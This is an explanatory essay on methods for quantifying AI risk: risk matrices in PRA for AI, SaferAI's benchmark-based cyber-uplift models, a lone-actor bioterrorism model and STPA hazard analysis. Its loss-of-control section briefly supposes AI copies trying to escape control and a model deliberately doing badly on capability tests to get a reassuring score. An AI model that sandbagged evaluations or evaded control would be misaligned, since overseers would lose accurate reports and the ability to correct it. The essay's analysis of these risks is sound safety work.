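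Each band has two everyday examples to help assessors place their estimates, but several are in the wrong band. Rolling a double six three times in a row is listed as an example of level 6, but its probability is 1 in 46,656, which is level 4. An assessor who relied on this example would give a devastating harm of about that likelihood a 6 instead of a 4. Seven heads in a row (1 in 128) is one band too high. Two poker hands seem to be swapped, since four of a kind (1 in 4,165) belongs in the band given for a straight flush (about 1 in 65,000), and vice versa.

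These slips are easy to correct, and none of them affects the idea behind the scales. But Wisakanto and colleagues reworded parts of the appendices between versions of the paper and left all of these entries unchanged. Assessors who had used the tables on real systems would probably have noticed that one level 5 begins at 15,000 jobs, so the tables may not have been tested in this way.

### Scoring a hospital attack

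Suppose an assessment covers one year. In one scenario, criminals use a model to write software that shuts down the computers of many hospitals at once, and about 2,000 patients die because their treatment is delayed. The numbers here are invented.

The framework breaks the likelihood into steps, each conditional on the one before:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse given capability) × P(harm given misuse)

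The assessor estimates a 0.5 chance that the model can write software good enough to get through the hospitals' defences. If it can, the chance that someone uses it this way within the year is 0.2. If someone does, the chance of an attack that kills about 2,000 people is 0.03. The overall probability is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.003, or about 1 in 333, which is likelihood level 6. Two thousand deaths is severity level 3, and in the matrix these two levels give a risk level of 5.

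An attack might also do much less damage, or much more. Assessors can give a scenario several pairs of levels to reflect this:

| Deaths | P(harm given misuse) | Overall chance | Likelihood level | Severity level | Risk level | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 2,000 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 10 |

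All three outcomes have a risk level of 5, so considering the whole range does not change the score. But expected deaths rise from 6 to 19, and more than half of the 19 come from the least likely outcome.

The score responds unevenly to new evidence. If a red team showed that the model definitely had the capability, the first probability would rise from 0.5 to 1. The chance of the main outcome would double to 0.006, but the risk level would still be 5. The 0.03, however, is the probability for one serious attempt. If ten groups each made an independent attempt, the chance that at least one caused 2,000 deaths would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%. The overall chance would then be 0.026 and the risk level 6. Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to consider how many opportunities there are for each step, and in this example the number of attempts affects the score more than confirming the capability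 does.

The assessor records the estimates in a log, along with the reasoning, the quality of the evidence, possible biases and the assumptions that would change the result.

### Keeping the highest estimate

One person can carry out an assessment, but Wisakanto and colleagues strongly recommend a team, which uses an adaptation of the Delphi technique for gathering expert estimates. Each member first makes an independent estimate. Where the estimates differ a lot, the members compare their assumptions and revise. They do not have to agree. If their estimates still differ, the team keeps the highest one, so as not to understate the risk.

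The Australian Government's *Inherent risk assessment*, part of a tool for agencies that use AI, similarly tells assessors to choose the higher rating when they are uncertain or disagree. This is a reasonable precaution when missing a danger would be much worse than a false alarm, but it pushes scores up as teams grow. If each assessor independently has a 20% chance of rating one band too high, there is a 67% chance that at least one person in a team of five will do so. Discussion should remove some of these errors, but a system assessed by five people could still look riskier than an identical one assessed by two, which is a problem for a framework meant to compare systems.

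The team also has to keep each assessor's likelihood and severity levels together. Suppose one assessor scores a likely but marginal harm (likelihood 8, severity 1, risk level 4) and another scores a very unlikely but extreme one (likelihood 2, severity 5, risk level 5). Taking the higher likelihood and the higher severity would give likelihood 8 and severity 5, a risk level of 9 that neither assessor believes.

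### The report card

When the team has finished, the workbook produces three documents. The first is a report card that describes the system and gives the highest risk level found in each of the taxonomy's ten groups. Separate columns show the results for single aspects and for pairs, with and without the propagation operators. The report card also gives the highest risk level in the whole assessment. The second document is a copy of the matrix showing how many scenarios fell into each cell, and the third is the full log.

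Assessors can also assign each scenario to one or more of six systemic dimensions:

- erosion of the social fabric
- unravelling of the economic system
- failure of critical infrastructure
- breakdown of governance
- breakdown of the environment
- disintegration of public health

The hospital attack would probably count under both infrastructure and public health. The report card shows the six results in a table and a radar chart. Whoever requested the assessment can replace the categories with others, such as those in a regulation.

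The workbook keeps the maximum score because an average would hide the worst risks. One scenario scored 9 and nine scored 1 have an average of 1.8. Double counting would also inflate a sum but not the maximum, and an assessor who works through dozens of aspects may record much the same attack several times under different headings.

However, the maximum doesn't show how risks accumulate. Suppose a system has 100 independent scenarios, each with a 1 in 100 chance of killing at least 700 people. Each has a risk level of 6, so the report card shows a 6, the same as for a system with only one of these scenarios. The chance that at least one of the 100 happens is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the assessor had described them as a single scenario with that probability, the report card would show a 7. The result therefore depends on how finely the assessor divides the scenarios. A developer who wanted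 a lower score could split a 1 in 10 risk into ten variants at 1 in 100 each.

PRA for AI says that reviewers always read the report card alongside the matrix and the log, so the score is not meant to be read alone. In this example the matrix would show 100 scenarios in one cell, which ought to prompt questions. But a reader could not calculate the 63% from the matrix, because it does not show whether the scenarios are independent or overlap. They would have to work that out from the log, which could contain hundreds of entries. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that reducing an assessment to a single figure for a system loses critical information, yet the report card includes one, and that is the figure people are likely to quote in a press release or a board meeting.

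### Testing the criticisms of risk matrices

The best-known critique, Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), examines the mathematics of risk matrices in general. It finds that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. A matrix can give the same rating to very different risks, and a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. Two people can also give the same risk opposite ratings because they have to interpret the categories. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) extends the list to 24 problems and adds that people recommend matrices especially when there is little or no data, which is the usual situation with catastrophic AI risk.

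PRA for AI avoids part of this problem because its levels have numerical limits, whereas many matrices use labels such as "likely" and "severe" that each assessor can interpret differently. The limits also make it possible to test whether the risk levels are in a sensible order, by multiplying the lowest probability in each cell by the lowest number of deaths.

The test does show that the matrix ranks some risks in the wrong order. A 1 in 10,000 chance of 3.5 million deaths, or 350 expected deaths, has a risk level of 6. A 1 in 10 chance of 700 deaths, or 70 expected deaths, has a risk level of 7. Being especially careful about catastrophes would not justify this order, because the larger catastrophe has the lower score.

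But reversals like this are rare, so by this measure the matrix is well designed. It has 48 cells, excluding those at likelihood level 0, and these form 1,029 pairs with different risk levels. Only six of the pairs are in the wrong order, and in most of those six the two cells have fairly close expected deaths.

The width of the bands causes much larger errors. A 1 in 2,000 chance of 400 million deaths falls in the same cell as the 1 in 10,000 chance of 3.5 million, so it also has a risk level of 6. Yet it represents 200,000 expected deaths, nearly 3,000 times as many as the risk of 70 expected deaths that gets a 7. Rearranging the scores could not prevent this. An assessor who had written down both probabilities and both death tolls would see at once which risk was larger.

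Cox's most serious criticism is that a matrix can be less accurate than a random guess when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that discusses the paper, notes that such correlation is quite common, since many situations combine likely small harms with unlikely large ones. This is probably true of AI as well.

Suppose a simple matrix scores likelihood and damage from 0 to 1, counts anything above 0.5 as high, and rates a risk "medium" if either one is high. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.4 and damage of 0.35 is "low", though its expected damage is 0.14. Another with a likelihood of 0.7 and damage of 0.05 is "medium", though its expected damage is only 0.035. If likelihood and damage add up to 0.75 for every hazard an organisation faces, as they do for these two, the matrix gets every comparison between a "low" and a "medium" risk wrong, whereas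 random guessing would get about half of them right.

The PRA for AI table does better than this, because its bands grow by multiplication and its scores roughly follow expected deaths, but it still adds some noise. For example, eight risks could each have 40 expected deaths, starting with a 1 in 10 chance of 400 deaths, with each later risk ten times less likely and ten times deadlier than the one before. The last would be a 1 in 100 million chance of 4 billion deaths. The table gives these eight risks levels of 5, 6, 6, 5, 6, 5, 5 and 6, in order. A developer who acted only on risks of level 6 or more would deal with half of them and leave the other half, solely because of where the band edges fall.

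Category edges can also distort spending. For a harm of severity 3, a safeguard that cuts the chance from 1 in 90 to 1 in 110 lowers the risk level from 6 to 5. A far better safeguard, which cuts it from 1 in 110 to 1 in 900, leaves the level at 5. Cox concludes that organisations cannot allocate resources effectively by using a matrix's categories.

Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel reached a similar view of risk matrices in the oil and gas industry. They studied 30 papers that recommended matrices and demonstrated their use, according to *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a summary of their work in the petroleum engineering journal JPT. Most of the papers assigned colours inconsistently, so that some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones. The researchers also found no published study showing that matrices improve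 decisions.

They reported that small changes in how a matrix divides its scales can greatly change the ranking of risks. In PRA for AI, the team's choice of assessment period can have the same effect. Consider a 3% yearly chance of 1,000 deaths and a 1 in 30,000 yearly chance of 4 million deaths. Over one year, both have a risk level of 6. Over five years, both become nearly five times as likely, but the first moves up to 7 while the second stays at 6, although the second has over four times as many expected deaths as the first.

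Readers can also misunderstand a 0 to 9 scale. Based on the lowest values in each cell, each extra point from 4 upwards represents, on average, at least twenty times as many expected deaths. Someone comparing a system that scores 4 with one that scores 8 might think the second is twice as dangerous, when it is closer to a million times as dangerous.

Experiments suggest that such mistakes are likely. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, tested 2,699 people online with matrices modelled on Britain's National Risk Register, where each likelihood band is five times as high as the last. A matrix did not always help people more than a short paragraph of text. People understood a matrix better when its axis labels grew with the values (1, 5, 25, 125, 625) than when they ran from 1 to 5. Making the cells larger towards the high-risk corner also helped,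 but less. With that design, people correctly answered 11 of 18 questions comparing risks, according to *The Risk Matrix*, a Winton Centre leaflet on the research.

The participants were members of the public, and professional assessors may do better. But Sutherland and colleagues also cite a survey in which only 56% of professional ecologists correctly read graphs with logarithmic scales, compared with 93% for graphs with ordinary scales. Printing the approximate expected deaths next to each risk level in PRA for AI would follow their advice and take little work.

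Some people who use risk matrices defend them. Julian Talbot (2018) considers them very effective for getting quick results from a workshop and for presenting data, but accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. Cox advises caution rather than a ban, along with a careful explanation of the judgements behind each rating. The log in PRA for AI serves roughly that purpose.

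Wisakanto and colleagues defend wide bands mainly because they avoid false precision. An assessor may be able to defend putting the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100", but nobody can defend a figure of 0.0031. The bands also save assessors from working out a margin of error for every estimate. This is a fair argument against single figures, but fixed bands give every estimate the same margin, however much the assessor knows. Suppose a team thinks the chance of an extreme harm could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. That range covers three likelihood levels, with risk levels of 6, 7 and 8. If the team keeps the highest, it reports an 8, as it would with good evidence that the chance was 1 in 20.

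## Modelling single threats with probability distributions

Placing every risk in a wide band lets an assessor compare many risks quickly, but it rarely shows how much a particular safeguard would help. Some researchers therefore model one threat at a time, setting out each step between an AI system and a harm. They estimate each step as a range of values and combine the ranges into a distribution for the total harm. In December 2025, SaferAI, a Paris-based non-profit, published a detailed method for doing this. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for risk modelling but does not specify how to do it.

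SaferAI's argument is partly historical. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, its LessWrong summary of the work, recounts that critics attacked the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 and that the NRC partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had focused on, and the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 developed from such events. Because the study's assumptions were in writing, critics could also dispute them one by one. SaferAI hopes that numbers will likewise let critics dispute specific claims about AI risk. A forecast that damage will rise tenfold is easier to prove wrong than a forecast that it will rise "significantly".

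### Choosing and building a scenario

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a six-step method. The first step is to choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. For cyber attacks, the attackers range from hobbyists to the most capable states. SaferAI's initial lists gave 560 combinations. The team narrowed these to nine by removing unrealistic ones and favouring attacks that have been common and in which it expected AI to help.

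In the second step, the team builds a model of each scenario from four factors:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

It then uses the ATT&CK catalogue to divide the probability of success into stages, such as getting into a network and moving around inside it. A stage goes into the model only if failing at it would end the attack. Adding stages makes each question easier to answer, but it also ties the model to one way of carrying out the attack, and real attackers may find others.

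The third step is to estimate the baseline, meaning the risk if attackers got no useful help from AI. The team uses police records, security companies' reports and past cases, and an expert reviews every baseline model. To test this review, SaferAI secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one expert, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer, and smaller errors might have been harder to spot.

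### How a benchmark score becomes a probability

The team must next estimate uplift, the increase in an attacker's success, speed or reach from using AI. Almost no data measure this directly, so the fourth step is to pick an indicator to stand in for it. SaferAI chose benchmarks because they are cheap and anyone can rerun them on new models. It kept two of more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The team ranks the tasks in each from easiest to hardest.

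In the fifth step, experts look at about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each one, they suppose that it is the hardest task a model can reliably solve, meaning more than nine times out of ten. They then estimate how likely attackers with full use of that model would be to succeed at a given stage. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. The best guesses for one stage might look like this (the numbers are imaginary):

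| Hardest task the model can reliably solve | Probability of success at this stage |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.20 |
| Task 1 | 0.22 |
| Task 2 | 0.25 |
| Task 3 | 0.32 |
| Task 4 | 0.45 |
| Task 5 | 0.60 |

When a developer releases a new model, the team finds where its score falls in the ranking. If the model can solve every task up to task 3, the probability is 0.32, and if its score falls between tasks 3 and 4, the team interpolates. The experts do not need to meet again, and the team can use the same table to estimate the probability for models that do not exist yet.

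The weak point is using a model's performance on a task to estimate how much it would help with an attack. Models do not solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty, and some experts told SaferAI that the task they were given had little to do with the stage they were estimating. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away access, so an expert estimating how much AI helps with phishing has to infer it from how well a model solves technical puzzles.

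### Combining the estimates

In the last step, the team connects the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable's probability depends on the variables that lead into it. The benchmark score leads into every factor that the experts estimated from it. The team then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each factor from the range an expert gave and multiplies the values to get a total. The totals form a distribution. All the values in one draw come from the same expert, so a pessimist's estimates stay together.

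Because the factors multiply, small changes add up quickly, as in this imaginary example:

| Factor | Baseline | With AI | Multiplier | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 | 21% |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 12 | 1.2 | 21% |
| Probability of success | 0.04 | 0.06 | 1.5 | 47% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.1 million | 1.1 | 11% |
| Expected annual damage | $40 million | $95 million | 2.4 | 100% |

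No factor rises by more than half, but the total more than doubles. SaferAI calculates the shares in the last column from the logarithms of the multipliers. These shares are one of the method's main attractions, because a defender can use them to decide where to spend money.

The final distribution is easy to misread because the simulation, as built, shows how unsure the experts are about *average* annual damage and leaves out how much damage varies from one year to the next. SaferAI says that the method can support claims such as an X% probability of more than $Y in annual damage, but such claims also depend on that variation. Suppose all the experts agreed that an attack had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The average is $1 billion a year, so the simulation would show a single spike at $1 billion and nothing at $1 trillion. SaferAI acknowledges that its method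 probably underestimates risks of this kind and recommends modelling them separately.

### Results for nine kinds of cyber attack

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by states. They held a Delphi exercise with human experts for only one, ransomware attacks on small businesses by a criminal group. Nine of the 43 experts they approached agreed to take part. They asked each expert for 50 estimates with reasons. The experts then discussed their estimates in a session led by superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) and gave a second set.

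This took too long to repeat eight times, so for the other scenarios the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues for this shortcut in general, because language models are cheap and fast enough to produce thousands of estimates and to repeat them as threats change.

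The researchers compared the baseline with two levels of AI. The first was the best AI available in October 2025, for which they used top scores of 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The second was a hypothetical AI that could reliably do every task in both benchmarks. The first level raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and the second raised it further. AI has improved a great deal since October 2025, so the second level may now be more relevant.

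Phishing by hobbyists had the largest increase at the first level, although the benchmarks are least suitable for that scenario. None of the four factors was the main cause of the increase in every scenario. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts thought more attacks would raise the risk of being caught.

Human and simulated experts can be compared only in the ransomware scenario. The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates compounded these differences, so the increase in total risk based on the human experts' estimates could be more than ten times the language model's. A minority of very high estimates also skewed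 the human distribution so much that its mean lay above the middle half of the results. Since the other eight scenarios rely on the language model, their totals may well be too low.

In the two remaining scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to *reduce* the risk. The simulated experts thought that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. For quantities, the model calculates the mean of an estimate as

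mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline damage from an attack is most likely $1 million but could be anything from $0 to $20 million, which gives a mean of $4 million. A simulated expert then estimates that with AI the damage is most likely $1.2 million, with a range of $0.5 million to $1.9 million, which gives a mean of $1.2 million. The most likely damage has risen by 20%, but the expected damage has fallen by 70%, only because the new range is narrower. The language model often gave ranges that were too narrow in this way, so the two falls are poor evidence that AI hinders spies or ransomware gangs.

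Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions, but think the results can help people set priorities. That is reasonable within a scenario, where the same estimators judged every stage. Comparisons between scenarios are less reliable, because the width of a range can change which scenario looks worse.

### Righetti's model of lone-actor bioterrorism

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti of GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance, uses a much simpler model for a rarer threat, an epidemic started deliberately by one person or a very small group. Righetti asks how test results about an AI system should change the estimated chance of such an epidemic. The model has six parameters: the number of people with different levels of training, the share with the technical ability, the share who would get past other obstacles,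 the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

In the main scenario, a future AI system raises the share of science graduates with the technical ability by ten percentage points and also helps with planning, and nobody adds new safeguards. These are the totals, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|
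| People with the ability | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% (10% to 40%) | 20% (10% to 40%) |
| Chance of an epidemic each year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Deaths if there is one | 2.5 million (0.1 to 10 million) | 2.5 million (0.1 to 10 million) |
| Expected deaths each year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

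Dividing the yearly chance of an epidemic by 20% gives an implied yearly chance of an attack of 0.75% without AI (about one attack every 130 years) and 5% with AI (one every 20 years).

The number of able people rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, because most of the newly able people come from groups whose members are less likely to try. Righetti also assumes that AI would make members of those groups twice as likely to try. Without that assumption, the increase would be roughly half as large. So a judgement about motives, which no test of an AI system can measure, affects the estimate about as much as doubling the number of able people.

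The total in the last row is 14,000, although 1.0% of 2.5 million is 25,000. The main reason is that the totals are medians of skewed distributions, and multiplying medians does not generally give the median of the product. The often-quoted increase of 12,000 expected deaths a year is therefore the difference between two medians. If the distributions are roughly lognormal, like the reactor frequencies discussed earlier, their means are about four times as high, at around 8,000 and 58,000, and the increase is about 50,000.

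This could affect a decision. Righetti values the 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, the level at which OpenAI's safety framework counts a harm as severe. Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower medians, with the yearly chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. At the same value per death, their increase is worth only $50 billion. The same model can thus put the AI system on either side of the line, depending on whose estimates a developer uses and whether it takes the median or the mean. (In a separate survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert's estimate for a somewhat different event rose from 0.3% to 1.5%.)

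Still, the model makes it easy to see where people disagree. Righetti put it online so that readers can enter their own numbers, and someone who thinks 1.0% is far too high has to say which of the six parameters is wrong.

### Using a Bayesian network to set a threshold

SaferAI uses a Bayesian network to combine the parts of one attack. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader network that would show whether the risk from AI has passed a limit. Passing the limit could trigger a response such as restricting a model's release.

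Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and an attack has two stages. Skilled attackers pass each stage with probability 0.9 and unskilled ones with probability 0.1. Each stage succeeds half the time overall, so an analyst who treated the stages as independent would give the whole attack a 25% chance of success. A network that includes attacker skill gives 41% (0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01), because skill affects both stages. If investigators see an attacker pass the first stage, the network raises the probability that this attacker is skilled from 0.5 to 0.9, and the probability of passing the second stage from 0.5 to 0.82.

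A network can also combine opinions with data. An analyst might treat an expert's estimate of 30% as three successes in ten trials. If a red team then succeeds in 12 out of 20 attempts, the combined estimate is 15 out of 30, or 50%. A more confident expert's opinion counts as more imaginary trials, so it takes more real evidence to change the result.

In September 2026, after a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues published a comparison of the two proposals. Its authors include people who worked on each, so it is well informed but not independent. The main differences are these:

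| | SaferAI's scenarios | Networks for thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How much harm would this kind of attack do, and which stages matter most? | Has the risk passed a limit that should trigger action? |
| What the model represents | One chain of stages, against a fixed defence | Linked causes, including defences |
| What it needs | Baseline records, a relevant benchmark for each factor, and experts with weeks to spare | Probabilities for every combination of causes, a steady supply of new evidence, and an agreed limit |
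| Main difficulty | Each model covers a small part of the risk | The network quickly becomes too large to fill in |

The last difficulty is that the number of probabilities to estimate grows quickly with the number of causes. If a variable has three causes and each can be low, medium or high, someone has to estimate its probabilities for 27 combinations. With six causes there are 729. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly show attacks leading to better defences, which then lead to fewer attacks.

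The proposal for thresholds is also less developed. It uses phishing as a case study but does not propose a definitive limit, and it treats how much risk is intolerable as a question for society that statistics cannot answer. It focuses on cyber attacks partly because the records are better than for other AI risks, but some of these records come from security companies, which may exaggerate a threat to sell products.

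Workshop participants expected the field to need several models. Two models may produce different estimates of total damage but still show that the same safeguard would reduce it most. That may be enough for a defender with a limited budget to choose a safeguard.

### Which inputs drive the result

In the ransomware exercise, the human experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack, which have no upper limit, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. Their disagreement grew as the tasks got harder. Better tests of AI systems would not settle most of this disagreement, because it is about how many criminals there are and what they would do.

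An error in the benchmark score carries over to every factor that depends on it, so if under-elicitation lowers the score, all of those factors will be too low. If an attack has ten stages and the estimated probability of success at each stage is 10% too low, the estimate for the whole attack will be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of what it should be. SaferAI expects that the chance of under-elicitation would matter more than any other parameter if its models included it.

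Other simplifications push the estimates up. The cyber models assume that attackers can use all of an AI system's capabilities, with no effective safeguards, and that defenders do not respond. Murray and colleagues say the first assumption would be easy to change by multiplying by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. They left this factor out because determined attackers can still get around the safeguards on leading models.

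The models also treat most factors as independent once the benchmark score is known. In reality, a more profitable attack will attract more attackers. Analysts can add such links, but they have to guess a number for each one, and SaferAI's modellers doubt that poorly estimated links would improve the result.

### What the chosen scenarios leave out

Nine scenarios are a small part of the possible combinations, and the workshop's participants thought that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the total risk. Like test results, a lower bound cannot show that a system is safe. Suppose a regulator will accept $1 billion of expected damage a year. The system fails if nine non-overlapping scenarios add up to $1.2 billion, but if they add up to $600 million, nobody knows whether it passes, because the unmodelled scenarios could add $100 million or $10 billion.

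Each scenario has gaps too. Suppose an attacker can try to get into a network in two ways, which succeed with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 44%. Analysts often add a "leak", an allowance for ways that nobody has listed, like the "other" category that Kaplan and Garrick proposed. A leak of 0.1 would raise the total to about 50%. SaferAI set all its leaks to zero to keep the models simple.

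SaferAI accepts that its choice of scenarios favours attacks that were common in the past, but argues that its estimates cover only the next year, when entirely new kinds of attack will probably be a small part of the risk. This is plausible for most years, but less so for 2025. Jackson, Raman and colleagues describe two campaigns that Anthropic reported. Early in the year, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations. By November, Anthropic had found a state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work on its own.

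### Asking for the total directly

In the comments on SaferAI's summary, a reader, Fabien, questioned whether the detail helps. He suspected that experts would give better estimates if someone described the AI system to them and asked for the total annual damage. They could then allow for things the model omits, such as companies improving their defences as losses mount, or using AI to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. Any of these could change the total more than a better estimate for one stage would.

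The modellers replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that experts asked a broad question may each be imagining a different attack. They cited research from the 1980s and 1990s in which breaking questions down improved estimates, but accepted that it might not apply here. They added that a single total would not show which stage to defend. Fabien answered that if experts agree about the parts but not the total, they must disagree with how the model combines the parts, and the method hides that disagreement inside a structure the organisers chose.

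Both sides have a point. An experiment could help settle the matter by having half of a group of experts estimate the total directly while the other half estimate the parts. SaferAI would like to use both approaches and check one against the other, but has lacked the time and the money to pay experts.

It has also suggested testing its models by publishing predictions before an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with AI and others without it, or by watching for large effects in the real world. One of its models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware group will carry out so many more attacks that security companies should notice. The model would need revising if they saw no such rise. Even if they did see one, it would be hard to tell how much of it was due to AI, because criminals' methods and AI systems are changing at the same time.

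### Why loss of control is harder to model

All these models concern people who misuse AI. SaferAI's paper says the method should also apply to loss of control, in which an AI system acts on its own in ways people cannot stop or correct. But several of the method's steps depend on things that exist only in cases of misuse.

Ransomware existed before AI, so an expert can use past attacks as a baseline and estimate how much AI adds. Loss of control over AI cannot happen without AI, so an expert has to estimate the whole risk without a baseline. Experts also have no equivalent of the ATT&CK catalogue to divide a loss-of-control event into stages, and no record of past catastrophes to show which stages matter.

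Counting attackers and attempts also works poorly for AI, because copies of one model may all behave alike, whereas ransomware groups decide separately. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies, and each has an independent 1% chance of trying to escape its control. About 100 will try, and the company will almost certainly see it happen. If there is instead a 1% chance that the model has a flaw that makes every copy try, the expected number is still 100, but most likely none will try, and at worst all 10,000 will try at once. A risk model that multiplied the number of copies by the chance per copy would give the same result for both cases.

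The indicator may also be unreliable, because a system inclined to evade control might deliberately do badly on tests of the abilities it would need. The most dangerous system could then get a reassuring score. Someone planning a ransomware attack, by contrast, has no influence over a model's score on Cybench. Using language models as estimators adds a problem that Jackson and colleagues call epistemic circularity. The estimators are built in the same way as the systems under assessment, and more capable ones might bias their answers.

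SaferAI's modellers seem to have accepted much of this. In their replies to Fabien, they agreed that loss of control is very different from the nuclear case and said they were pursuing a "more qualitative" approach to it.

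## Hazard analysis without probabilities

Safety engineers already have the kind of qualitative approach SaferAI's modellers were looking for. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has long argued that component failure rates are a poor guide to the safety of a complex system. In her alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts look for unsafe decisions and interactions without assigning probabilities. Since 2025 several groups, one of which included a SaferAI researcher, have applied STPA to AI.

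### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Car ferries in Washington state once came to a standstill because rental cars could not drive off them, even though the ferries, the cars and their anti-theft devices all worked as designed. The rental company had fitted the devices to disable a car if it moved with its engine off, as a car does on a ferry.

Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander in *STPA Handbook*. The lander had sensors in its legs to detect touchdown, so that its software could shut off the engines. The sensors also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. This was normal, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements, and the software shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. An analyst who multiplied the failure rates of the legs, sensors, engines and computer would have missed this accident, because none of them failed.

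In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson describes an Air Force system with two pressure relief valves. An extensive PRA had correctly found that both valves were unlikely to fail together. If the first did not open, the operator was supposed to open the second. But the designers had wired the indicator light to show that power had reached the first valve, whether or not it had opened. When the first valve stayed shut, the light came on anyway, so the operator did not open the second, and there was an explosion.

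Suppose each valve failed once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures were independent, both valves would fail once in a million attempts. But because of the light, the operator would not try the second valve when the first failed, so the pressure would go unrelieved once in 1,000 attempts.

An analyst who had noticed the wiring could have added it to the fault tree, like the shared power supply in the reactor example. Leveson replies that anyone who noticed the wiring should have fixed it rather than assigned it a probability. That is good advice when the repair is cheap, but some flaws are expensive or impossible to remove, and a developer still has to decide how much they matter.

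Leveson also thinks that software and management decisions have no meaningful failure rate. Pumps wear out, so past failures give some idea of how often similar pumps will fail. Software doesn't wear out, but a design error in it produces the same fault whenever the same conditions arise, and a backup computer running the same program will have the same error. A language model is partly random, so testers can measure how often it fails on a fixed set of prompts, but the figure may not hold for the prompts that real users write. Nobody has a failure rate for managers' decisions to cut a testing budget. Leveson complains that analysts either leave such factors out or make up a number for them.

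Engineers disagree about whether software failures can be treated statistically. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes one standard under which assessors cannot use software failure rates the way they use hardware failure rates. Another standard, IEC 61508, recommends testing software statistically.

### The four steps of STPA

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. In her view, accidents happen when the people and programs in charge of a system do not keep it within safe limits. Leveson and Thomas divide the analysis into four steps:

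1. The analyst lists the losses that the people with a stake in the system want to prevent, and then the hazards. STPA uses "hazard" in a narrow sense, for a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. A leak of radioactive material from a plant is a hazard, but the wind that carries it to a city is not, because the plant's engineers cannot control the wind.
2. The analyst draws a diagram of who or what directs whom, and what feedback comes back. Each controller, whether a person, a team or a program, acts on a picture of the thing it controls, and this picture may be wrong.
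3. For each instruction in the diagram, the analyst considers four ways it could be unsafe. Someone might not give it when it is needed, give it when it is dangerous, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. The analyst looks for the causes of each unsafe action. These include reasons why somebody would give a bad instruction and reasons why others might not carry out a good one.

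The analyst assumes the worst case throughout. An unsafe action stays on the list even if a safeguard should catch it, because the safeguard may fail.

### Deciding whether to release a model

Suppose a developer has a testing team that reports to a release committee, which tells engineers which models to put online. The developer wants to prevent deaths and serious damage to other people's computers. One hazard is that the public can use a model whose safeguards are too weak for its abilities. Another is that people who depend on a model for essential work suddenly lose access to it.

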